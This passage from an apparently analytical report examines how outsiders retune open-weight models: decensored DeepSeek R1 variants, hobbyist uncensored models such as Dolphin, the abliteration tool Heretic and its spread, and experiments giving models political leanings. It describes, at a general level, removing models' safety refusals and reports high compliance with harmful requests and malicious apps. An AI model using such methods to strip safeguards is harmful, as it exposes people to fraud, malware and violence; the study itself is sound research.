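If Naseh and colleagues are right, Perplexity had little censorship to remove from the 70-billion-parameter model, so that model's good behaviour at 16 bits is weak evidence that the retuning worked. The results for the full-size model are much stronger evidence, because nobody disputes that the full R1 was heavily censored.

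### Microsoft's version changed values in two directions

Microsoft published its own retuned R1, called MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. The company trained it on about 350,000 examples about blocked topics, almost nine times as many as Perplexity used, and made them without users' queries. According to the announcement by Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, the team collected keywords, turned each into several questions, translated the questions into various languages, and used R1 and Microsoft's internal models to draft the answers and reasoning.

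The team also added 110,000 examples about safety and when not to comply, taken from the public training data for Tulu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the same project, Microsoft therefore trained the model to refuse fewer requests about Chinese politics and more about things like fraud and theft.

Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, compares the retuned model with the original R1 and R1 1776. The test of blocked topics used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. A language model at Microsoft scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it addressed the question. For harmful requests, Microsoft used 320 prompts from HarmBench, a public test set.

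| Microsoft's measurements | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Satisfaction with the replies (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

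According to the card's written summary, MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples", but "blocked" is a mistake for "unblocked". Hassan and colleagues write that the model "successfully responds to" 99.3% of the prompts.

R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 were equally good at not refusing, so the extra 310,000 examples used to train MAI-DS-R1 made almost no difference on that measure. They may have improved its replies, though. Hassan and colleagues suggest that R1 1776 scored lower on satisfaction because its responses were "templated" and, though factual, sometimes irrelevant. If so, Perplexity's training partly replaced one set of stock answers with another. There is some reason to doubt the size of the satisfaction gap, because Microsoft was comparing its own product with a competitor's and used its own model as the judge.

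The result for Chinese mathematics is harder to dismiss, because those problems have definite answers. R1 1776 lost more than eight points in Chinese but almost nothing in English. Microsoft calls this "a significant regression" but gives no cause. Perplexity also tested mathematics, but its English benchmarks could not have revealed the problem. MAI-DS-R1 had far more new training and lost nothing in Chinese, so this kind of damage is avoidable.

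The four-point difference between R1 and R1 1776 on harmful requests is about 13 of the 320 requests, too few to show that removing R1's political refusals weakened its other refusals. In the models' written reasoning, R1 1776 produced harmful material less often than R1, at 32.5% against 39.4%. MAI-DS-R1's improvement is much too large to be noise. In examples that Hassan and colleagues print, R1 and R1 1776 complied with a request for a romance-scam script, under an educational disclaimer, and MAI-DS-R1 declined. MAI-DS-R1 also cited copyright in declining to reproduce the lyrics of a Billy Joel song, which both other models had written out.

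MAI-DS-R1 comes somewhat closer than R1 1776 to the third level of value change, installing a chosen set of values, because Microsoft decided what the model should start refusing as well as what it should stop refusing. But the additions came from an existing public dataset and were mostly about when to refuse. Neither company tried to give R1 priorities to guide its advice across all subjects.

Microsoft also trains its own language models, so its success is weak evidence of what amateurs can do. It is better evidence that the original developer has no special advantage over other well-equipped companies. Firms outside the AI industry are interested in this kind of work too. Thomson Reuters' *thomson technical report* argues that "a wide range of institutions" can reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models, although this claim is about performance, not values.

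### Suppressed knowledge is easier to restore than missing knowledge

Both companies retuned a model that already contained most of the information it withheld. The full R1 could describe the Tiananmen protests when prompted the right way, and it could summarise an article about them. Microsoft used R1 to draft some of the answers that it then used to train the retuned model to respond freely.

Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used in building R1, censored only 13.4% of the prompts that R1 censored. Perplexity reported 73% for the same model, but it used a quite different set of prompts, so the two rates are not comparable. The 13.4% figure also suggests that much of R1's censorship on those prompts came from late training, after the model had already learned the facts.

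This is common in Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sometimes answers a sensitive question with false claims and sometimes answers the same question correctly. When asked afterwards whether one of its answers was true, it can often tell. Fine-tuning such a model to be honest makes it more truthful about censored topics. A retuner can restore this kind of knowledge by changing when the model uses it, without adding new facts.

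Training a model to follow a narrow political line can take equally little data. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples mixed with 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science mostly held up. It also began to censor other Chinese topics that the 30 examples had not covered. Small amounts of data can therefore move a model toward or away from censorship, but the effect sometimes spreads beyond the topics the trainer intended.

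If a developer had filtered a subject out of the pretraining data, 40,000 fine-tuning examples would teach the model little beyond their own content. A retuner would have to supply the missing facts through continued pretraining, which is much more expensive than fine-tuning.

The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, notes that Chinese rules allow no more than 5% "illegal" content in training datasets. If a developer applied such a rule strictly to pretraining, outsiders would have much less to restore. R1 1776 therefore shows that an outsider can reverse late, narrow training, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider can change values a model picked up in pretraining.

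The mistake about Qin Yongmin doesn't fit this account well, because R1 1776 got facts wrong that the original R1 had right. Perhaps the new examples taught R1 1776 what an answer about a dissident usually contains, and it gave those typical details for Qin.

### Removing refusals does not remove a narrative

A model can answer every question and still slant its answers the way a government wants. The China Media Project argues that Chinese propaganda mostly works this way. The Party's term is "guiding public opinion", which covers not only deletion but also choosing which facts to stress and drowning out unwelcome ones with preferred material.

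The group's researcher Alex Colville asked several versions of R1, in Chinese, how many schoolchildren died in badly built schools in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. People in China are allowed to discuss this subject within limits. DeepSeek's model praised the government's rescue work and its "deep sorrow" for the victims, but gave no number.

Colville also tried smaller versions of R1, described by their makers as uncensored, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In Chinese, these followed the same pattern, treating official statistics as the only accurate ones. They therefore could not find any figures on how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese, although pollsters there measure this regularly. In English, the uncensored model gave a figure of 50–60% and then listed reasons to doubt it. When asked how many people in the United Kingdom identify as Scottish, it simply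 gave a percentage.

Colville, a journalist, asked only a handful of questions, and he does not identify the uncensored models as R1 1776. Some of his findings may also reflect the limits of a small model. But his test does show that a model labeled "uncensored" can stop refusing questions and still frame its answers as a censored model would.

A much larger audit supports the distinction. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21,708 trials on nine models that can interpret images. They scored refusal separately from state-aligned framing, meaning answers that advance the Chinese government's official account. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell and state-aligned framing rose. Asking questions in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such framing, including in models from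 outside China. The Qwen generations also differ in size and design, so the trend may not result from a policy. Still, counting only refusals would have made the newer models look freer even though their answers had become more state-aligned.

It is less clear how R1 1776 frames its answers. The stock passages about Taiwan are gone. Those passages repeated the official story rather than refusing to answer, so Perplexity did remove the crudest part of that story. Its judges also looked for "overly sanitized" replies. But these tests cannot rule out that an answer that looks complete is slanted by which facts it includes and how it orders them.

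Naseh and colleagues came closest to testing framing when they compared both models' answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which they used as a standard. In 69.8% of cases, GPT-4.1 rated the answers obtained from the original R1 through prompting as closer to o3-mini-high's than R1 1776's were. The researchers suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased or further from neutral. But the comparison does not show in which direction the answers differed, and some of the difference may come from length, relevance or factual mistakes.

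Testing across languages is also incomplete. Rager and colleagues checked for refusals in English and Chinese, and Microsoft used 11 languages, but neither measured framing. Given the findings of Colville and of Yang and colleagues, a good result in English offers little reassurance about Chinese. A better test would ask R1 and R1 1776 the same open-ended questions in Chinese and have informed readers with different politics rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

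### Whether R1 1776 became "Americanised"

Perplexity describes R1 1776 as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". The number in the name is the year of the American Declaration of Independence, and some users took it to mean that the company had swapped one country's propaganda for another's. In *Ethical Issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, Fizzarolli called American propaganda "just as disgusting as Chinese propaganda" and objected to what she saw as nationalist branding. Another user reported that Perplexity's chief executive had called the model "Americanized". A third asked why anyone would retune a model for this one subject when R1 was already easy to persuade.

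Other users in the discussion defended the release. One argued that removing obvious censorship raises no ethical problem, and that the name refers to the freedom of speech that Britain had denied its colonies. Another, who objected only to the name, pointed out that people uncensor American models as well. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* described open-weight models as a source of soft power for their developers, whose values the models tend to reflect, and called Perplexity's work a positive effort to make a model reflect its user's values instead.

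The defenders are right about the most blatant cases. A user who asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989 is better off with an account of it than with a refusal, and this is not an especially American opinion. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* also found that the original R1's answers about American politics were very similar to those of Western models, so there is little sign that it needed Americanising on other subjects.

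The critics have a better case about how Perplexity chose its training data. Perplexity asked experts which topics the Chinese government censors and trained on those. It did not look for subjects that American companies or users prefer to avoid. That scope was reasonable for a product, but it does not justify calling the model "unbiased". Perplexity also wrote or chose 40,000 training answers about China and has not disclosed their sources, so outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. The false biography of Qin Yongmin overstated his prominence in the resistance. This is only one example, but it is the kind of mistake the critics would predict.

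The lower similarity to o3-mini-high counts against the charge if "Americanised" means answering more like an American model, because the original R1 was usually closer to OpenAI's model. But the result is consistent with the charge if the word means becoming more hostile to the Chinese government than a typical American model would be. The choice of baseline also matters, and on a question such as Taiwan's status it nearly determines the result. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that its baseline models were mostly Western, and that Chinese ones could have given different results.

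The critics' accusation, if true, strengthens the feasibility premise. If Perplexity only removed DeepSeek's restrictions, it showed that an outsider can undo some of a developer's choices, but the values that remain are mostly still DeepSeek's. If it also gave the model an American view of China, as the critics believe, it installed values of its own on that subject. R1 1776 would then be a worse product by Perplexity's stated standard, but a stronger counterexample to the claim that only the original developer can set a model's values.

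## Uncensored community models: who makes them and how far they spread

Perplexity and Microsoft retuned R1 with paid staff and company hardware. Uncensored models mostly come from individuals and small groups who publish on Hugging Face. Eric Hartford is one of the best known, and he has written about his reasons and the work involved.

### Hartford's models and his reasons

In 2023 Hartford released uncensored versions of WizardLM, an assistant made by training one of Meta's raw LLaMA models on answers collected from ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused some requests and moralised about others, so WizardLM learned to do the same. Hartford removed as many refusals and "biased answers" from the training set as he could find, trained LLaMA on the rest, and otherwise kept the original training method. According to the card for one of the results, QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, he wanted a model with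 no alignment built in, "so that alignment (of any sort) can be added separately". Quixi AI is the current name of Cognitive Computations, a group Hartford founded.

Hartford had argued that different cultures and political groups should each have their own model, but he also has other reasons for wanting uncensored models. A novelist may need a villain who does terrible things, and many assistants refuse to write one. Hartford also thinks that wanting to know how a bomb works is quite different from building one. And he thinks a model running on his computer should do what he wants, just as his toaster and car do.

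Hartford's plan for others to add alignment separately matters more for the feasibility premise than any of these reasons, because he removes refusals, the first level of value change, so that other people can work at the third.

Hartford's next project, the Dolphin family, followed the same plan on a larger scale. He announced in *Dolphin* that he and a group of volunteers had collected about 4.5 million answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and filtered out refusals, evasions and bias. Each user could then add a "personalized alignment LoRA", an adapter trained on that user's values.

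Later versions moved away from this plan as Hartford began adding some character himself. In *dolphin 2.2 70b*, he promises a model that can give personal advice and "will care about your feelings", and in *dolphin 2.6 mixtral 8x7b*, he mentions restoring the empathy data "due to popular demand". So some users of a model advertised as free of alignment were asking for more of a particular value.

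The way users were supposed to add their values also changed. In the card for its 2025-generation model, *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Cognitive Computations tells users "You decide the alignment", but they do so through the system prompt, a written instruction given to the model before each conversation. Writing a system prompt is much easier than training an adapter, but it doesn't change the model's defaults.

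### What the work took

Hartford trained the 7-billion-parameter WizardLM on four rented A100 GPUs in about 26 hours. He gives no price, but at $2 per GPU-hour the run would have cost about $208. Dolphin 2.6, which started from the larger Mixtral 8x7B, took three days on four A100s, or about $576 at the same rate. The 70-billion-parameter Dolphin 2.2 took five days, or $960. Rental prices were probably higher at the time.

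These sums don't include the cost of failed runs or data. Hartford recalls in *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b* that he started training Dolphin 2.5 the day after Mistral AI released the original model, and had to restart twice as the software was updated. He doesn't report the cost of 4.5 million answers from OpenAI's models, which may well have been the largest expense. A hobbyist could have paid for WizardLM-Uncensored, but Dolphin needed outside support. Hartford thanks a financial sponsor, Cognitive Computations credits a grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with making the first Dolphin possible, and four companies supplied the computing for Dolphin 3.0.

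The work required the skills of a good software engineer, which most people lack, but not a research team. Hartford adapted someone else's filtering script, worked out with friends why his training was slow, and found a way around a bug that stopped the finished model from saving.

### Objections to Hartford's case

In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford published objections that GPT-4 had written at his request. Among them were that people will use such models to incite violence, that extremist groups will get their own model along with everyone else, and that the toaster comparison fails because a model affects many people besides its owner. He also published GPT-4's replies, mainly that the law should punish misuse, as it does dangerous driving. He concluded that his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct".

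The objection to the toaster comparison is a good one, because owning a machine doesn't settle what someone may do to other people with it. The comparison with driving doesn't support Hartford's argument either, since the police can see cars. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, points out that people run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developers cannot monitor them. It also cites a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research an attack, so the extremist case isn't purely hypothetical.

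But all of this is about whether people should make uncensored models, assuming they can. A reader's comment under Hartford's original post is more relevant to whether they can. The reader could see how to spot refusals, but asked how Hartford would recognise a biased answer without applying his own bias.

Hartford's filter reflected his own judgment but left much of OpenAI's in place. The answers he kept were still ChatGPT's, with its tone and its choice of which facts to mention. He believes ChatGPT has "a liberal and progressive political bias". *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) partly supports that kind of claim. It analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that those trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left, although the measurements were often unstable. If ChatGPT's ordinary answers lean left as well as its refusals, Hartford's filter would have missed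 much of the bias.

Hartford's models still refused some requests. A user of Dolphin 2.5 complained that it had declined a request about something illegal. Someone, apparently Hartford, replied that he had trained it on data with no refusals but the base model still had its opinions, so the user would need a system prompt.

### What automation did to the number of makers

Hartford's account covers one unusually skilled and well-connected maker. To see how many others there are, researchers at the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. Their *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

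The search returned 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. GPT-5 classed 3,471 as original uncensored models, 8,164 as repackaged copies, 547 as merges and 178 as malicious datasets, and rejected the other 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The broad picture is probably right, because a model is easy to classify when its maker advertises on the model card that it never refuses, but the counts are only approximate.

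At least 1,055 accounts had published an original uncensored model. Of those accounts, 61% had published only one, while 22 accounts had made 31% of all the originals.

According to 10a Labs, making an uncensored model before November 2025 required a working knowledge of how language models represent things internally. That month people began using Heretic, a program by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates abliteration. Over the next four and a half months, makers released an average of about 338 original uncensored models a month, up from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055, or about 92 new accounts a month, compared with 29 before. Makers who used Heretic were also less likely to stop after one model (49%, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning).

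This is strong evidence that a lack of skill had been holding people back. Computing costs didn't suddenly fall in November 2025, and there is no obvious reason for demand to have tripled. Heretic may not explain the whole rise, though. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, and if that share held for the whole period, people using other or unnamed methods made about 155 models a month, which is also well above 89. Some of those may be Heretic models with incomplete labels, since 21% of all originals have no indication of how they were made.

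WYSU similarly quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, as saying that uncensoring a model used to require a senior data scientist and now requires an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. Schwartz sells protection against such models, but the growth in their number supports his claim. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

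However, the skill required has fallen for only one task, removing refusals. A program can check whether an edit has worked by counting the model's refusals. It can't check as easily whether a model puts workers' interests first, so automated refusal removal is weak evidence of how soon a nontechnical trade union could install its own values.

Weidmann's motive is similar to Hartford's. He told NPR that "a very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He therefore treats the companies' control over the models most people use as real, even though his own program lets others easily remove part of that control from a copy of a model.

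### The accounts and the registry that carry the models

After a maker publishes a model, other people often quantize it, convert it to a convenient format and republish it. 10a Labs found that this work is far more concentrated than making the models. Three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 copies, and one of them, mradermacher, produced 36%. Only 24% of the makers also repackaged models.

Not all of the distributors are motivated by a cause. mradermacher takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users about them. Another of the three, RichardErkhov, has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored. A good part of the spread of uncensored models is therefore a by-product of general conversion services.

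Distributors also repackage some makers' models more often than others. Other accounts made about 1,800 repackaged copies of the 192 originals by the maker huihui-ai, an average of about nine each. Originals by other makers averaged about two copies each.

Copies make a release hard to undo. The third large distributor, Triangle104, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the survey, but 10a Labs says that copies of its models persist elsewhere. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms. Kapoor and colleagues describe original releases as irreversible, and the same applies to community models, even if their makers later regret releasing them.

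10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and identified 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Dolphin powers 499 of them, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama's library of ready-to-use models includes Dolphin by default, so a developer can add it with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

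The timing supports that explanation. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before Heretic. Developers weren't waiting for more uncensored models, so an easy way to install one probably mattered more to them than a larger supply. Dolphin must also have benefited from being an early and well-known family, and the survey can't separate that effect from the effect of being in Ollama's library.

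10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. It classed the rest as "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the total were document-processing tools and 37% were general chatbots. The 25% is also a share of projects rather than users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or seven each on average, so many may have hardly any users.

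### Compliance and downloads

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, surveyed 8,608 repositories of modified models and tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe requests, with five unmodified models for comparison. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, a figure from an earlier preprint of the same study.)

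GPT-5 judged the answers here too, but Sokhansanj first compared its verdicts with his own on 300 of them, and they agreed 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. The sample of models is weaker, because 20 out of 8,608 is very few and the five unmodified models were a general baseline rather than a matched original for each variant. Still, the 60-point gap leaves little doubt that most such models do what their makers intended.

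The modified models still failed to comply with some requests. About 3% of their responses were errors or nonsense, and most of the other failures were ordinary refusals. Model size made no consistent difference, and some 14-billion-parameter variants did as well as 70-billion-parameter ones. Compliance rose least on requests for biased or stereotyped content. Sokhansanj suggests that the makers may not have prioritized this. If so, even makers at the first level are choosing which refusals to remove.

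Sokhansanj also gives the best indication of scale. All the repositories he could track had about 43.1 million downloads in total by September 2025, compared with 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary open-weight model. His search terms included "roleplay", which would have brought in some models that had not been uncensored. Download counts also don't measure how many people use the models, because one person may download a model many times and another may use it through a website without downloading it. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many hosts, he found one uncensored model among 529.

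Lin, Li and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of which had over a million downloads each. They used the recorded relationships between models and datasets to find them, and all 84 models they checked at random were uncensored. But the most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a raw model that Mistral AI published itself. It is included because they count any model without safeguards as uncensored. That definition suits a study of cybercrime, but it means their total overstates how much outsiders have changed models.

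The evidence on repackaged copies is less consistent. 10a Labs regards repackaging as the step that makes a model usable at scale. Sokhansanj reports that repositories labelled as quantized make up 47.5% of the repositories he counted but only 10.1% of downloads. But he also attributes 21.5% of downloads to one account, mradermacher, which repackages models. Both figures can be right only if many quantized copies lack the label, so 10.1% probably understates their share of downloads.

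### A company that bought a value change

Venice.ai sells access to AI models and advertises privacy and few restrictions. It commissioned Dolphin's makers to fine-tune Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, to refuse as little as possible. According to its model card, the resulting model, *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, was the new default on Venice's service.

OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* reports a refusal rate of 2.2% for the model, against 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. The 2.2% is Venice's own figure, and OpenRouter was announcing a partnership. Rates of 71% and 64% are only possible if the test consisted largely of requests those models decline, so they don't show how often Claude refuses an ordinary user.

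Venice shows that a company can get a value change without employing anyone who knows how to make one, because the skill can be bought, just as computing can. In July 2025 OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) listed the model at $0.20 per million input tokens, so customers didn't pay a premium for it. The Dolphin team made a second model for Venice's role-play characters. According to *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, its training included two stages of continued pretraining, which goes well beyond removing refusals.

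The commission also shows how closely commercial and hobbyist work are connected. 10a Labs counted 73 community copies of the Venice model and 77 GitHub projects that used the model or Venice's service. An outsider's choice about refusals became the default for Venice's customers. Most of Mistral's other choices presumably stayed the same, since the brief was to reduce refusals.

### Political leanings after the refusals are gone

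*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) is the clearest test of what remains in a model after abliteration. Ko compared two open-weight models, Bolt from the American company NVIDIA and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with abliterated versions of each. Each model judged pairs of opposed statements about Taiwan and about Tiananmen in 1989. Ko posed the questions in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified characters used in mainland China.

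The score for a pair is the probability that the model answers yes to the statement on Taiwan's side, minus the probability that it answers yes to the one on Beijing's. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the pair scores +0.5. An average of +1 means the model always sides with Taiwan, −1 means it always sides with Beijing, and 0 means it favors neither. Abliteration might make a model more likely to answer yes to everything, but the subtraction largely cancels that out.

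Abliterating Bolt changed its scores by at most 0.06, far less than switching between traditional and simplified characters did. The original model scored +0.58 on the sovereignty statements in traditional characters and +0.05 in simplified ones. It accepted "Taiwan is part of the PRC" with probability 0.06 in traditional characters and 0.91 in simplified. Abliteration mostly made Bolt agree more often with both sides.

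Qwen changed more. The abliterated version no longer refused any question about 1989, and its scores rose by between 0.21 and 0.34. But its answers to all three forms of the Taiwan question still described Taiwan as part of the People's Republic, and it still used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 as its own. The Chinese government's position on Taiwan was evidently not stored along with the refusals.

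Ko tested only two pairs of models, all heavily quantized, and the edit had only partial effect in some of Bolt's weights, which may partly explain why so little changed. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, also uses Taiwan's constitution as the reference point. That affects what counts as a high score, but it can't explain the small difference between a model and its abliterated copy, since both were scored on the same scale. The result also agrees with what Colville found when he asked uncensored versions of R1 questions in Chinese.

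Testing a fine-tuned model such as Dolphin in the same way would be harder. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning can shift a model's score on a popular political questionnaire, and that politically rich text and neutral text don't produce different shifts. If Dolphin scored differently from the Llama model it started from, the difference might come only from the further training, whatever text was used. A fair test would need a third model, fine-tuned on neutral examples of the same kind. Abliteration avoids this problem because it doesn't train the model on new text.

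Ko also tried telling the abliterated Qwen what position to take. A four-sentence system prompt raised its score to between +0.93 and +0.97 in every form of the question, a much larger effect than editing its weights had. Users of Dolphin 3.0 are meant to add their own values in roughly this way, and on this one issue the method worked very well as long as the prompt was in place.

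## Experiments that give an open model new values

Anyone who wants a model to show a value without a system prompt has to train the model to do so. Since 2023, academics and a few independent researchers have tried this with values they chose in advance. Most picked American party politics, because questionnaires that place people on the left or right already existed.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning models

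In early 2023 David Rozado, an associate professor in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires. Fourteen classed its answers as left-leaning, according to the Manhattan Institute (2023), the American think tank that published his results. He then fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to lean right and half-jokingly named it RightWingGPT. The views he wanted it to express included support for the traditional family, low taxes and little regulation, and opposition to drug legalisation (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*, 2023). He reports in the Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems* that the computing cost $300.

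Rozado later made a left-wing and a right-wing version of GPT-3.5-Turbo for about $2,000 in total, according to *How Chatbots became Political*. He trained the left-wing version on sources such as The New Yorker and the right-wing version on sources such as National Review. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), he concluded that "modest amounts" of political text can steer a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum.

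Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so these results aren't evidence about open-weight models. But they show that one academic with a small budget had the skill to give a model new values.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, of Brown University and the University of Michigan, did something similar in *PoliTune* (2024) with two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning parts of Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, graded each post from 0 to 3 on whether it expressed the intended politics, and wrote an instruction that the post could answer.

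At first the researchers trained the small models on the posts themselves, with 9,000 examples for the right and 11,000 for the left. The models picked up the posts' bad writing along with their politics. One strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, and gave the reason that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy. A Mistral model trained on the left-wing posts described itself as a libertarian.

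Llama 3 70B then wrote two opposed answers to each instruction, which gave 2,800 preference pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left. In one right-wing pair, about finding credible sources on geopolitical history, the preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one on the New York Times and the BBC. The researchers trained an adapter on the pairs with DPO, using a single data-centre GPU.

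GPT-4 scored the models' answers to five prompts from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and the models also took the Political Compass test, a popular questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. On both tests the models moved in the intended direction. The five prompts are a very limited test, though, because they cover only the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology, and the ideology prompt appears twice.

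The conservative answers in this dataset are also only Llama 3's imitation of what a conservative would write. In Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024), Reda says the team can make a model answer like "a person who leans left on the political spectrum", or do the opposite. More exactly, the model answers like another model's imitation of such a person.

### Why a shifted questionnaire score is weak evidence

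Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on neutral text can also change a model's Political Compass score. The change was statistically significant for Mistral in every task they tried, political or not, and for Gemma in three-quarters of the tasks of each type. A new score from a single fine-tuned model therefore proves very little.

This objection only slightly weakens Agiza and colleagues' results, because they trained the same model in both directions with the same method. A general side effect of fine-tuning should push both versions the same way, but the two versions diverged.

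But researchers can also change a model's questionnaire score without training it. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), they did this by describing an ideological persona in the prompt. Every model with at least 70 billion parameters moved toward the left-libertarian corner of the political compass when given a left-libertarian persona. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar shifts from adjusting a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words it draws on, while the model was running.

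A training experiment should show more than a changed score. The model's new leaning has to appear without a prompt asking for it, and on subjects the training examples never mentioned.

### How far a trained lean spreads

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tried to give an open model new values. They wrote 200 questions about economics and prepared three sets of answers in dry academic prose, one right-leaning, one left-leaning and one balanced. They also wrote 100 questions about music, such as which song suits a long drive, and prepared two sets of answers, one from a conservative country fan and one from a progressive who likes indie and hip-hop.

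Most of their experiments used GPT-4.1, a closed model, but they repeated the work on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. Each retuned model then answered 159 questions, ten times each, about other subjects, including criminal justice, education and health. Each time, it chose between a left-coded and a right-coded option.

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Left-coded choices |
|---|---|
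| No further training | 38.6% |
| Balanced economics | 32.1% |
| Right-leaning economics | 20.7% |
| Left-leaning economics | 45.5% |
| Right-coded music taste | 12.2% |
| Left-coded music taste | 53.6% |

Most political fine-tuning studies lack a control like the balanced version. It moved to the right of the original model even though its answers took no side, so comparing with the original would make the right-wing training look much more effective than the left-wing training. Compared with the balanced version, right-wing training moved the model 11 points to the right and left-wing training moved it 13 points to the left. On the same test, GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded option 23% of the time after right-wing training, 60% after balanced training and 84% after left-wing training.

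The effect on ordinary answers is much smaller. When a language model rated Gemma's free-text replies on a scale from 0 to 1, giving Gemma right-wing economic values shifted the ratings by 0.04, and left-wing economic values shifted them by 0.09. Forced choices reveal a slight preference that a person chatting with the model might never notice.

Graham and colleagues trained all 16 of their Gemma adapters in about 1.3 hours on a single GPU, which would cost under $3 at $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of producing the data with a stronger model and checking it, but the datasets are small enough for one person to read in a day or two. Two of the three authors list no institution.

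They also compared training with prompting, by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in a system prompt. On economics, the prompt produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects, the right-wing examples had little effect as a prompt and much more as training data. With the left-wing examples the gap was small, and on criminal justice there was none. This is good evidence that training does something prompting can't for the right-wing examples, but fairly weak evidence for the left-wing ones.

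*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) also studied how political stances spread from one topic to another, using four models fine-tuned on six topics. The training needed only one 48-gigabyte GPU.

A likely explanation is that pretraining has already taught these models which opinions tend to go together. People who write in favour of low taxes often also support long prison sentences, so a few hundred examples about taxes can bring out the associated opinions too. Someone can therefore give a model a familiar ideology with very little data.

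This may be a nuisance for people with less typical combinations of views. Suppose a trade union wants a model that sides with workers on pay and is traditional about family life. Training it on examples about pay would probably make it more progressive about families too, so the union would need separate examples about family life. One of Graham and colleagues' GPT-4.1 models gives some support for this. After they trained it on the musical opinions of a snobbish classical-music lover, it moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment, though nobody had chosen either change.

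### From a written principle to a training pair

A written constitution gives the person retuning a model more control over its combination of values, because each value has its own statement and examples. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early version of the method, a model compared two answers using written principles, such as an instruction to choose the more honest or less harmful one. Its choices became training data.

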